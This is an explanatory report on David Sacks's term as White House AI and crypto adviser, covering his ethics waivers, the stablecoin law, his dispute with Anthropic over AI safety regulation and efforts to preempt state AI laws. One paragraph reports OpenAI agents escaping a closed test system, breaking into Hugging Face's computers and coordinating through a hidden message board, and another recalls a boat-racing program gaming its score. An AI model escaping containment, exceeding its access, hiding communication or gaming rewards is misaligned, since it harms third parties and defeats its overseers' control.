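# David Sacks on AI safety regulation

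## One adviser for crypto and AI: the office, the crypto laws and the link between them

David Sacks is an American technology investor who served from January 2025 to March 2026 as the first White House "AI and crypto czar", the informal name for the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He met Peter Thiel as a student at Stanford, joined him at the payments company PayPal, and later founded Yammer, a workplace messaging business that Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion. In 2017 he started Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups. In 2020 he started the *All-In* podcast, which he hosts with three other investors. The New York Times reported in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) that he gave $1 million in 2022 to a group supporting JD Vance's Senate campaign, and that in 2024 he held a dinner at his San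 Francisco house that raised $12 million for Donald Trump.

In office, Sacks argued against most new safety rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. He wanted federal law to override state law, which is called preemption, so that AI companies would not face fifty sets of rules. He also accused some of those companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve their own interests, for instance by burdening rivals. During the same months, he was asking Congress to pass new rules for cryptocurrency. Congress passed a crypto law that he had worked for, and its text gives some idea of what regulation he will accept.

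### The office and its limits

Trump announced the appointment on 5 December 2024 and wrote that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in AI and crypto, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). The position was new and needed no Senate confirmation. Sacks held it as a special government employee, a temporary federal adviser who may serve at most 130 days in any 12 months and keep outside work. He took no salary and stayed a partner at Craft.

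Sacks himself wanted this arrangement. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited press reports from December 2024 that the planned role had shrunk because he did not want to divest from Craft or take a full-time post that would require confirmation (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of a five-day week comes to exactly 130 days over a full year. But federal ethics guidance counts any day on which an adviser does more than trivial work, wherever he does it, so a few work emails from California could use up a day. In a later letter, Warren and seven other members of Congress put the administration's 130th business day at 25 July 2025 and asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The White House maintained that he counted only the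 days he worked as czar, but it had not published a tally.

His formal powers were modest. Trump's crypto order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) created a President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets and made Sacks its chair. The members included the Treasury secretary, the attorney general and the heads of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Agencies had 30 days to list every rule affecting digital assets and 60 days to tell Sacks which ones to keep, change or scrap. The group had 180 days to send the president a report proposing a federal framework. It could recommend rules but not issue them. The order did not change the agencies' legal authority, and only Congress could pass statutes.

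His formal role on AI was even smaller. A second order issued the same day (Federal Register, 2025) assigned him, the president's science adviser and others to draft an AI Action Plan.

Sacks's influence came mainly from his access to Trump, which left him little need for the power to sign regulations. According to The New York Times, he and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in the Oval Office in July 2025 against the ban on direct chip sales to China, and Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended.

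### What he sold and what he kept

Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings so that he could take the job, and at least $85 million of that was his own, according to a government ethics memo of 5 March 2025 cited by Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. They sold Bitcoin and other coins, as well as shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies, which are harder to sell. The largest that Weiss named were BitGo, which stores crypto assets for clients and made up about 2.5% of his total assets, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin and made up about 1.1%.

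A federal criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless their agency finds the interest too small to influence them and grants a waiver. The White House granted Sacks one for crypto in the March memo. The waiver, quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, covers matters "of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, so he could work on rules for the whole industry while owning parts of it. The White House reasoned that his remaining crypto stakes, under 3.8% of his investments, were too small to sway him.

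He received another waiver for AI. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dated it to June, while the Times dated both waivers to March. The date matters somewhat because Sacks negotiated the sale of 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates in May. His lawyers denied that he had ever lacked the AI clearance he needed, and his spokeswoman said none of his holdings gained from the deal.

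The Times investigation, published on 30 November 2025, counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft, including 449 with ties to AI and 20 with ties to crypto. The government paperwork listed 438 of the 449 as ordinary software or hardware companies. These figures count companies, not money, and so many software firms advertised some AI feature by late 2025 that 449 probably overstates how concentrated his interest was. But his public filings give neither the value of his remaining stakes nor the dates of his sales, so an outsider can't produce a better number.

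Craft's stake in BitGo is a clearer example than the totals. BitGo serves issuers of stablecoins, the kind of crypto token that Sacks's first big law regulates. It advertised its services as a fit for the new law and filed to go public two months after Congress passed it. Craft owned 7.8% of the company, worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman answered that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That is fair, since the law is general, but a law that enlarges a market helps the firms already serving it, even if it doesn't name them.

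Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an interview for the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), carried by Michigan Public. She compared them to a pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him money. In a statement reported in The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), he accused the Times of stringing together anecdotes that did not support its headline. The newspaper stood by its reporting.

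He also said that the Office of Government Ethics, the federal ethics agency, had approved his waivers. But according to the passages Warren quoted from the crypto memo, the White House only consulted the office and kept the decision for itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

None of this shows whether the policies were good. Craft's portfolio has no bearing on whether the arguments for the crypto laws are sound. Even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a vocal opponent of Sacks, told NPR that his bigger problem was with Sacks's judgment.

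### The crypto laws

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a constant price, usually one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar, hands out a token and promises to return the dollar on request. If the issuer has lent the dollars out or lost them, the last holders to ask may get nothing, and the fear of being last can start a run, as it can at a bank.

The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, addresses that danger. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Congress Enacts Comprehensive Stablecoin Legislation*, a permitted issuer must hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, in cash, insured bank deposits, Treasury securities with 93 days or less to run, or similarly safe short-term assets. Each month the issuer must publish the makeup of its reserves and submit to an outside audit, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify the figures under penalty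 of perjury. The issuer may not pay interest to holders, and it counts as a financial institution under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering.

In return, the industry got legal recognition. According to another law firm, Paul Hastings, in *The GENIUS Act*, the law specifies who may issue a stablecoin and which federal or state regulator oversees the issuer, and it makes clear that a compliant stablecoin is not a security. The bill passed the Senate 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented it as a way to protect consumers and support the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency.

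Sacks promoted the bill on television and worked to move it through Congress, though he credited Trump with winning over the holdouts. By the time Sacks left office, the stablecoin market had grown by more than 20%, to over $315 billion, as DL News reported in *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. The growth suggests that companies find the rules worth complying with, but it is no evidence of whether the reserves would hold in a panic.

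According to Sacks, stablecoins make up only about 6% of the value of all crypto tokens. The CLARITY Act was meant to cover the rest. The bill, which is more than 600 pages long, would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, with the CFTC getting the larger share. The House passed a version in 2025.

Sacks's best argument for legislation is that a founder choosing where to build a company wants to know what the rules will be in ten or twenty years, and only a statute can offer that. He thought highly of Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman whom Trump had appointed, and said that no law would be necessary if someone like Atkins were certain to run the agency forever. Recent history supports Sacks. The SEC pursued crypto firms aggressively under President Biden, but under Atkins its enforcement actions against the industry fell by 60% in 2025, according to DL News. Much of the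 industry's relief thus came from a change of personnel, which the next president can reverse, so companies have reason to want the rules in law.

Opponents said the bill would write lenient rules into law. Critics told NPR in *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) that giving the smaller regulator oversight of most of crypto was the industry's way of avoiding close scrutiny. Crypto executives denied this. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase argued that people who hate crypto should also want it regulated.

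In November 2025 Sacks predicted that the bill would pass and said the administration was negotiating with about a dozen Senate Democrats to reach the 60 votes it needed. On 15 September 2026, after he had left the post, a motion to take up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50. The bill was still pending on 22 October, according to EconoTimes's *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not finish it before the session ends in early January 2027. The more ambitious half of the crypto programme, which was meant to outlast Atkins, is therefore not in place.

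### Why one office for both

Sacks gave his fullest account of the link in an interview on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which the firm posted as *David Sacks* (2025) on 3 November 2025. StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) includes a transcript. When the hosts asked why crypto and AI belonged in one portfolio, he answered that both technologies are new, that people fear them because they know little about them, and that both come from an industry whose culture is very unlike Washington's. He saw himself as a bridge between the industry and Washington.

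Sacks then volunteered that his mandate on crypto was "in a way" "pro-regulation", while AI was "kind of the opposite". He said crypto founders had begged for rules they could follow, but the SEC under Biden had prosecuted them without saying what the rules were. On AI, he said the Biden administration had rushed to regulate before anyone had worked out how people used the technology or what its real dangers were. He argued that heavy AI regulation would make America lose its race with China.

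He has explained the difference mostly as a reaction to what his predecessors did in each field. A more general principle would cover both crypto and AI, although he doesn't state it in these words: a company should be able to find out in advance what the law allows, and then act without asking permission. Prosecution without published rules violates that principle, and so would requiring a licence for each new AI model. He calls what he wants to protect "permissionless innovation". He argues that start-ups are rare in drugs, defence and banking because approvals go to whichever firm has the best lobbyists. Delay adds to the harm. He spoke of chip export licences that had been pending for two years, in a business where a new model arrives every three or four months, so a product would often be replaced before it was approved.

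This is a serious argument, but the GENIUS Act is hard to reconcile with it. Under the law, which Sacks called "historic", only permitted issuers may offer a stablecoin, and they face bank-style supervision, although banking is one of his own examples of a field that regulation has closed to start-ups. The law also requires monthly public reports, although in AI he treated duties to report to government as the first step towards compulsory approval of new models.

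A defender of Sacks could say that the hazards differ in kind. An auditor can count Treasury bills, but no one has an equally settled way to measure whether a frontier model is dangerous, and a rule that targets the wrong quantity may do harm and no good. Sacks comes close to this argument when he complains that officials acted before they understood the technology. But he had just said that people don't know much about crypto either, and there he concluded that Washington should write the rules quickly. If ignorance is the problem, that seems to be a reason to require more disclosure from AI companies, which is the milder kind of rule he distrusts.

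The two industries' legal positions probably explain Sacks's different stances on crypto and AI laws better than any principle does. A new statute helped crypto companies, which could not be sure their business was lawful, but could mainly restrict AI companies, which could already sell their products. One of the podcast's hosts said the crypto industry was fairly united in wanting rules while AI companies were split, and Sacks agreed that the split was a big problem. In both fields his position is close to what start-up founders and their investors wanted. That is an inference from the record and does not prove bad faith, since a man who describes his job as explaining Silicon Valley to Washington might be expected to share their views. It does mean his support for crypto rules is weak evidence that he would welcome a well-drafted AI safety law.

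Sacks appeals to American leadership in both his crypto and AI programmes. He wants crypto to move onshore and American AI to beat China's. On a 2026 All-In panel he called regulators "supporting players" and entrepreneurs the main characters, a description that could apply to either industry. He has also said that he does not oppose all AI regulation, only the idea that regulation decides who wins.

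Sacks also wants a single national rulebook in each field, and he asked for one for AI in December 2025, the day after Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The crypto precedent only partly fits that aim. The GENIUS Act replaced a patchwork of state and federal guidance, but with detailed federal duties, and it left state regulators in charge of some issuers.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture can also be made against the crypto laws. Critics of the CLARITY Act accuse the crypto industry of picking its own regulator, which is capture by the ordinary definition. Sacks uses the term more narrowly, for approval systems that big companies can manage and small ones can't, so he could reply that clear crypto rules let newcomers in. That reply works better for CLARITY than for GENIUS, which requires small issuers to pay for monthly audits just as large ones do.

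### Departure

Sacks announced in an interview with Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that he was leaving the post because he had "used up" his time under the 130-day limit. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an administration official who confirmed the exit and the limit, and adds that Sacks had not served the days consecutively. His explanation is plausible for someone who had spent fourteen months in a half-time job, but it is incomplete. The statute caps the days served in any 365-day period, so old days drop out of the count as time passes, and the limit explains a break more easily than a permanent exit.

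Some coverage of Sacks's departure hinted at political reasons. Bose's Reuters report noted that earlier that month Sacks had said the United States should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, a rare public break with the administration's position. Bose did not present the remark as a cause of his departure.

Sacks kept a formal role as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), alongside the science adviser Michael Kratsios. Trump had said from the start that Sacks would lead the council. Its members include Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen. Sacks pointed out that the council could make recommendations on technology beyond AI. He told Bloomberg that he would also keep helping to advance the AI policy framework that the White House had released the week before. Jay Clayton later took over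 as special adviser.

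## His quarrel with "AI doomers" and with Anthropic

Sacks argues against AI safety rules partly by criticizing the people who ask for them. He calls them "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. His main target has been Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He makes four logically independent claims: that the doomers' warnings were wrong, that Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulation, that rich donors bought the public's distrust of AI, and that the danger worth fearing is "Orwellian" government.

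### The August 2025 predictions

On 9 August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole post with approval.

Sacks argued against the "rapid take-off" scenario, in which one lab builds a model good enough to do AI research, the model improves itself, each version speeds up the next improvement, and soon no rival can catch up. He said the leading models had similar benchmark scores and companies kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't happen during a take-off. He counted five American companies competing at the frontier. He also expected a major role for open-source models, which he credited with 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and good business for start-ups building specialised products on top of the big models. He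 thought people would still direct the work, because models needed heavy prompting and repeated checking and were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". He called predictions of mass job loss overhyped.

Much of this described the market that week, and Sacks acknowledged that it "could change", so some of the description may no longer have held in December 2026.

Competition between the labs has continued. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how much computing certain logic problems need. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release. Ten days is a very narrow gap on a hard problem, but the gap between labs can be wider on other tasks. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario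 Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, described a test of 70 text games with hidden rules. Claude Opus 5 solved 20% of the hardest games, while its rivals solved under 5%.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed close to the best closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind. These comparisons exclude models the labs have not released. Kahn reported that in August 2026, for instance, OpenAI had an unreleased model that it judged to pose "critical" cybersecurity risks.

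Later results have weakened Sacks's claim about human direction. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People still picked the problems, and OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, so checking still matters. But the work took much less back-and-forth than Sacks described. AI has also begun to direct some AI research. In a study that Jaffe and Sherburn published the same month, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts.

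An incident in July 2026 complicates the question of whether models set their own objectives. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test system and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Arguably, they were only pursuing a task in a way nobody wanted, but that is roughly what many safety researchers had warned about.

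The evidence on jobs is mixed. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, answered Sacks with a survey that recorded a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Sacks was right that the apocalypse had not arrived, but his claim that people lose jobs only to someone who uses AI better looks weaker for young workers.

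So he was right about the market and mostly wrong about how long people would have to guide AI. Having several evenly matched labs is reassuring for anyone who worries that one company or machine will rule everyone else. His mistake bears on a different worry, that developers can't reliably control what they build. A close race doesn't help with that, and it may leave each lab less time to check its work.

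### The charge of regulatory capture

The quarrel with Anthropic became public in October 2025. On 13 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published in his newsletter a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the shapes are real creatures. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". He recalled a boat-racing program that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had watched at OpenAI in 2016. The program learned to circle and set its boat on fire because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark's policy proposals were mild by comparison. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs,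 mental health and misaligned systems.

Sacks answered the next day in a post that said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A couple of days later, in another post, Sacks denied that the government was targeting Anthropic and said the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025).

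Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which listed the company's government work, including a $200 million defence agreement, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress. It had therefore backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

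Sacks's suspicion has some basis. A company that already writes safety protocols spends little to comply with a law requiring them, while a less careful rival has to build a new department. Talk of danger also helps market a company that presents itself as careful, and legislators can lower a law's revenue threshold after it passes. Sacks could also point to Clark's remark in his speech that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Clark was urging his colleagues to listen to labour groups and religious leaders before the crisis came, but a hostile reader could easily take the remark as a wish to exploit one.

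SB 53 still fits the charge poorly. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote, so the law covered Anthropic and a handful of giants, but not the start-ups that Sacks said it was hurting. Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major lab to support the bill. If such rules protected big companies in general, more of them should have wanted the rules. By 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology were instead accusing safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Anthropic alone may still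 gain at the expense of other giants, but that has little to do with start-ups.

The words "principally responsible" are even harder to defend, because Anthropic's support for one California bill can hardly explain the thousand AI bills that Sacks said were moving through state legislatures. He had given that figure at an Amazon conference in June 2025, where he blamed a "doomer cult", CIO Dive reported.

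Some critics outside the industry agree with Sacks that talk of extinction serves AI companies, but they think it has led to too little regulation rather than too much. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that the big companies' warnings drew politicians towards voluntary rules and a weaker European AI Act. Both accounts treat the warnings as a tactic, but that doesn't settle whether the warnings are true.

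Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that the company tries to design rules that slow frontier labs and help smaller competitors, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said new models would be stuck waiting for testing while China raced ahead. Sacks summarized the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful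 to centralize".

Kahn answered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is limited, since opening a restaurant takes far less money than starting a frontier lab. I think a duty to publish safety documents gives an incumbent little to capture, while an agency that must approve each model before release gives it a good deal. Sacks's argument is therefore much stronger against an approval agency than against the California law that started the quarrel.

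### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich supporters of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced his $1 billion funding figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The donors she names include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest source.

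In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars since 2014 for work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival. In a later post on X, she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which made up more than half of her new total of about $1.1 billion. Using a higher count of grants, she reaches $1.5 billion.

As a measure of safety funding, $1 billion is now too low. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Most of the large grants described there pay for research, though, so it would be odd to call them a publicity campaign. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million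 to a new organisation working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

In 2026, the New York Post reported an even larger figure, the Bull Moose Project's claim that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the passage and calls it deceptive. The Next Web puts Coefficient's giving since 2014 at about $7 billion across all causes, including global health, so the $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

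Some of the money does go on persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a decade of grants that funded efforts to urge elite institutions to take extinction seriously and to place people in labs, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigning aimed at the public came later and is much smaller. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on its programme for online creators, and ControlAI, a British group, sponsored an episode of a popular science show that drew 1.8 million views. Sacks has a reasonable point that donors shaped the debate among policymakers, but his claim was about the public.

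For evidence he cited surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, traced the numbers to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The two countries differ in so many ways that we can't infer a cause from the gap. Sacks himself said at Davos in January 2026 that optimism was lower in Western countries generally, which is hard to explain with a theory about a few American donors.

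The fears people report are better evidence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic would presumably have preferred a different answer, so the finding deserves some weight. Even if donors spent heavily to make Americans fear extinction, Americans mostly worry about other things. Amodei blames "a crisis of trust" and thinks the industry has yet to deliver on its promises, which at least fits those worries.

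The industry has also been spending money to gain political influence. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025 with $100 million, and its aims mostly matched Sacks's, according to Fortune (2025). Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it has since raised more than $140 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog, linked a nonprofit affiliated with the network to fake social media accounts, one of which posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. The nonprofit responded that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

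Safety advocates set up a rival network, Public First. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's tally for The Intercept, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this on one losing candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Sacks also endorsed Innovation Council Action, which announced a $100 million budget but made a faltering start, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*.

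The November elections went badly for the industry's side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million and found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losing candidates. Candidates lose for many reasons, but these results make it harder to believe that either side can buy public opinion on AI.

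### "Orwellian" AI

Sacks has his own fear about AI, and in the August 2025 post he wrote that the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power". His example was the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter. Sacks reads them as proof of government censorship through the company's safety team. An AI model could monitor people and control what they learn far more than a social network could, because it can read everything they write to it and answers their questions directly. Sacks's remedy is many competing models, including open ones that no single authority can alter.

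This is why he objects to state laws against "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado's 2024 law covers unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. A lender's model might never see an applicant's race and still reject one racial group more often, because incomes and credit histories differ between groups. Sacks argues, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, that developers will protect themselves by adding "DEI layers" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that censor or distort what a model tells people. Once a state can require one such layer, a later government could demand another for its own purposes. He tied this to his feud with Anthropic by accusing the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media.

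Defenders of these laws say they regulate decisions about people, not political speech. Colorado's law is aimed at systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and California's employment rules apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. American courts have recognised discrimination by impact in employment since 1971, and the same principle should apply when an employer replaces an unfair written test with unfair software. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the well-funded fight over AI safety was drawing attention away from civil rights. The text of Colorado's law does support Sacks on one point. As passed, it exempted chatbots that answer questions only if their use policies prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, a condition that affects what a model may say.

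His claim that Anthropic is responsible for all this is less convincing. SB 53 concerns safety protocols, and the campaign against biased algorithms comes largely from civil rights groups. Weiss-Blatt's original count of doomer money explicitly excluded spending on fairness and discrimination. Amodei also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than most major competitors.

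The administration Sacks served also has a way to influence what models say. Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. A buyer may set conditions, and the order did not bind models sold to the public. Still, officials have to decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to please them.

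Competition among labs offers limited protection when the government is the customer. In 2026, after Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump said it was made up of "leftwing nut jobs", Fortune (2026) reported. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, although a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

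## The attempt to override state AI laws

Sacks objected to what Colorado's discrimination law required. He also thinks that even if each state AI law were sensible on its own, there would be too many of them, and a few large Democratic states would end up deciding the rules for everyone.

### The patchwork argument

Sacks made his case for overriding state laws in a post on X on 8 December 2025, which was reported by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and sell access to it over the internet. Sacks called this "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets the federal government regulate. He wrote that the states were instead creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes, often in contradiction with each other". Some Republicans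 wanted their own states to outlaw political bias in AI, but he warned them that such laws would have "limited effectiveness" because Democratic states like California have the most market power. He also invoked the race with China again. In June 2025 he had told the Amazon conference that China was perhaps three to six months behind, according to CIO Dive.

The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. A start-up with ten employees has to read the same statutes as a company with ten thousand, so each new set of rules costs it proportionally more. Building one model for California and another for Texas is also expensive, so many developers would build for the strictest large state and sell the result everywhere. Texans would then live under rules written by people they can't vote out. The free-market R Street Institute makes the same point about large states in *Trump AI Executive Order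 Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*. Even CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, which opposes the administration's approach, says it is easy to sympathize with the concern, citing the burden of complying with different state privacy laws, which multiplied because Congress never passed a national one.

Sacks's evidence for the patchwork was his count of a thousand state bills. When Trump signed the order against state AI laws, Sacks added that over 100 had already passed and that 25% were in California, New York and Illinois. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) called the claim about 1,000 bills "much repeated but disputed". CSIS gives nearly the same totals for 2025, so the dispute is about what they measure. Most of the bills had not become law, and they covered subjects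 as different as deepfakes, children's safety and frontier models. Sacks said he wanted to leave the children's laws alone. The three states have about a fifth of the country's population, so a quarter of the bills is not far above their share. The count shows that legislators are very interested in AI, but not how many conflicting duties a start-up faces.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt at preemption was a clause in Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing rules on AI and automated decision systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists the House version's narrow exceptions, which included state measures that promote AI and laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud statutes. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a version that would have let states regulate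 AI but denied those that did access to a $500 million broadband fund. Neither version would have replaced state rules with federal safety rules.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, while Sacks campaigned for the administration's approach outside it. At the June conference, Sacks urged technology executives to "get organized and speak out on behalf of industry". The plan collapsed after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, hesitated at the last minute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

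Administration officials and Republican lawmakers then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A coalition of more than 250 organisations urged Congress to refuse, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Keeps Trying to Disarm States*, and this attempt also failed, in December. Steve Bannon blamed Sacks for both defeats. *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quotes him telling Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation". Bannon had a grudge against Sacks, but the 99 to 1 vote against the clause means that almost no Republican senator would defend it in the end.

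### The executive order of December 2025

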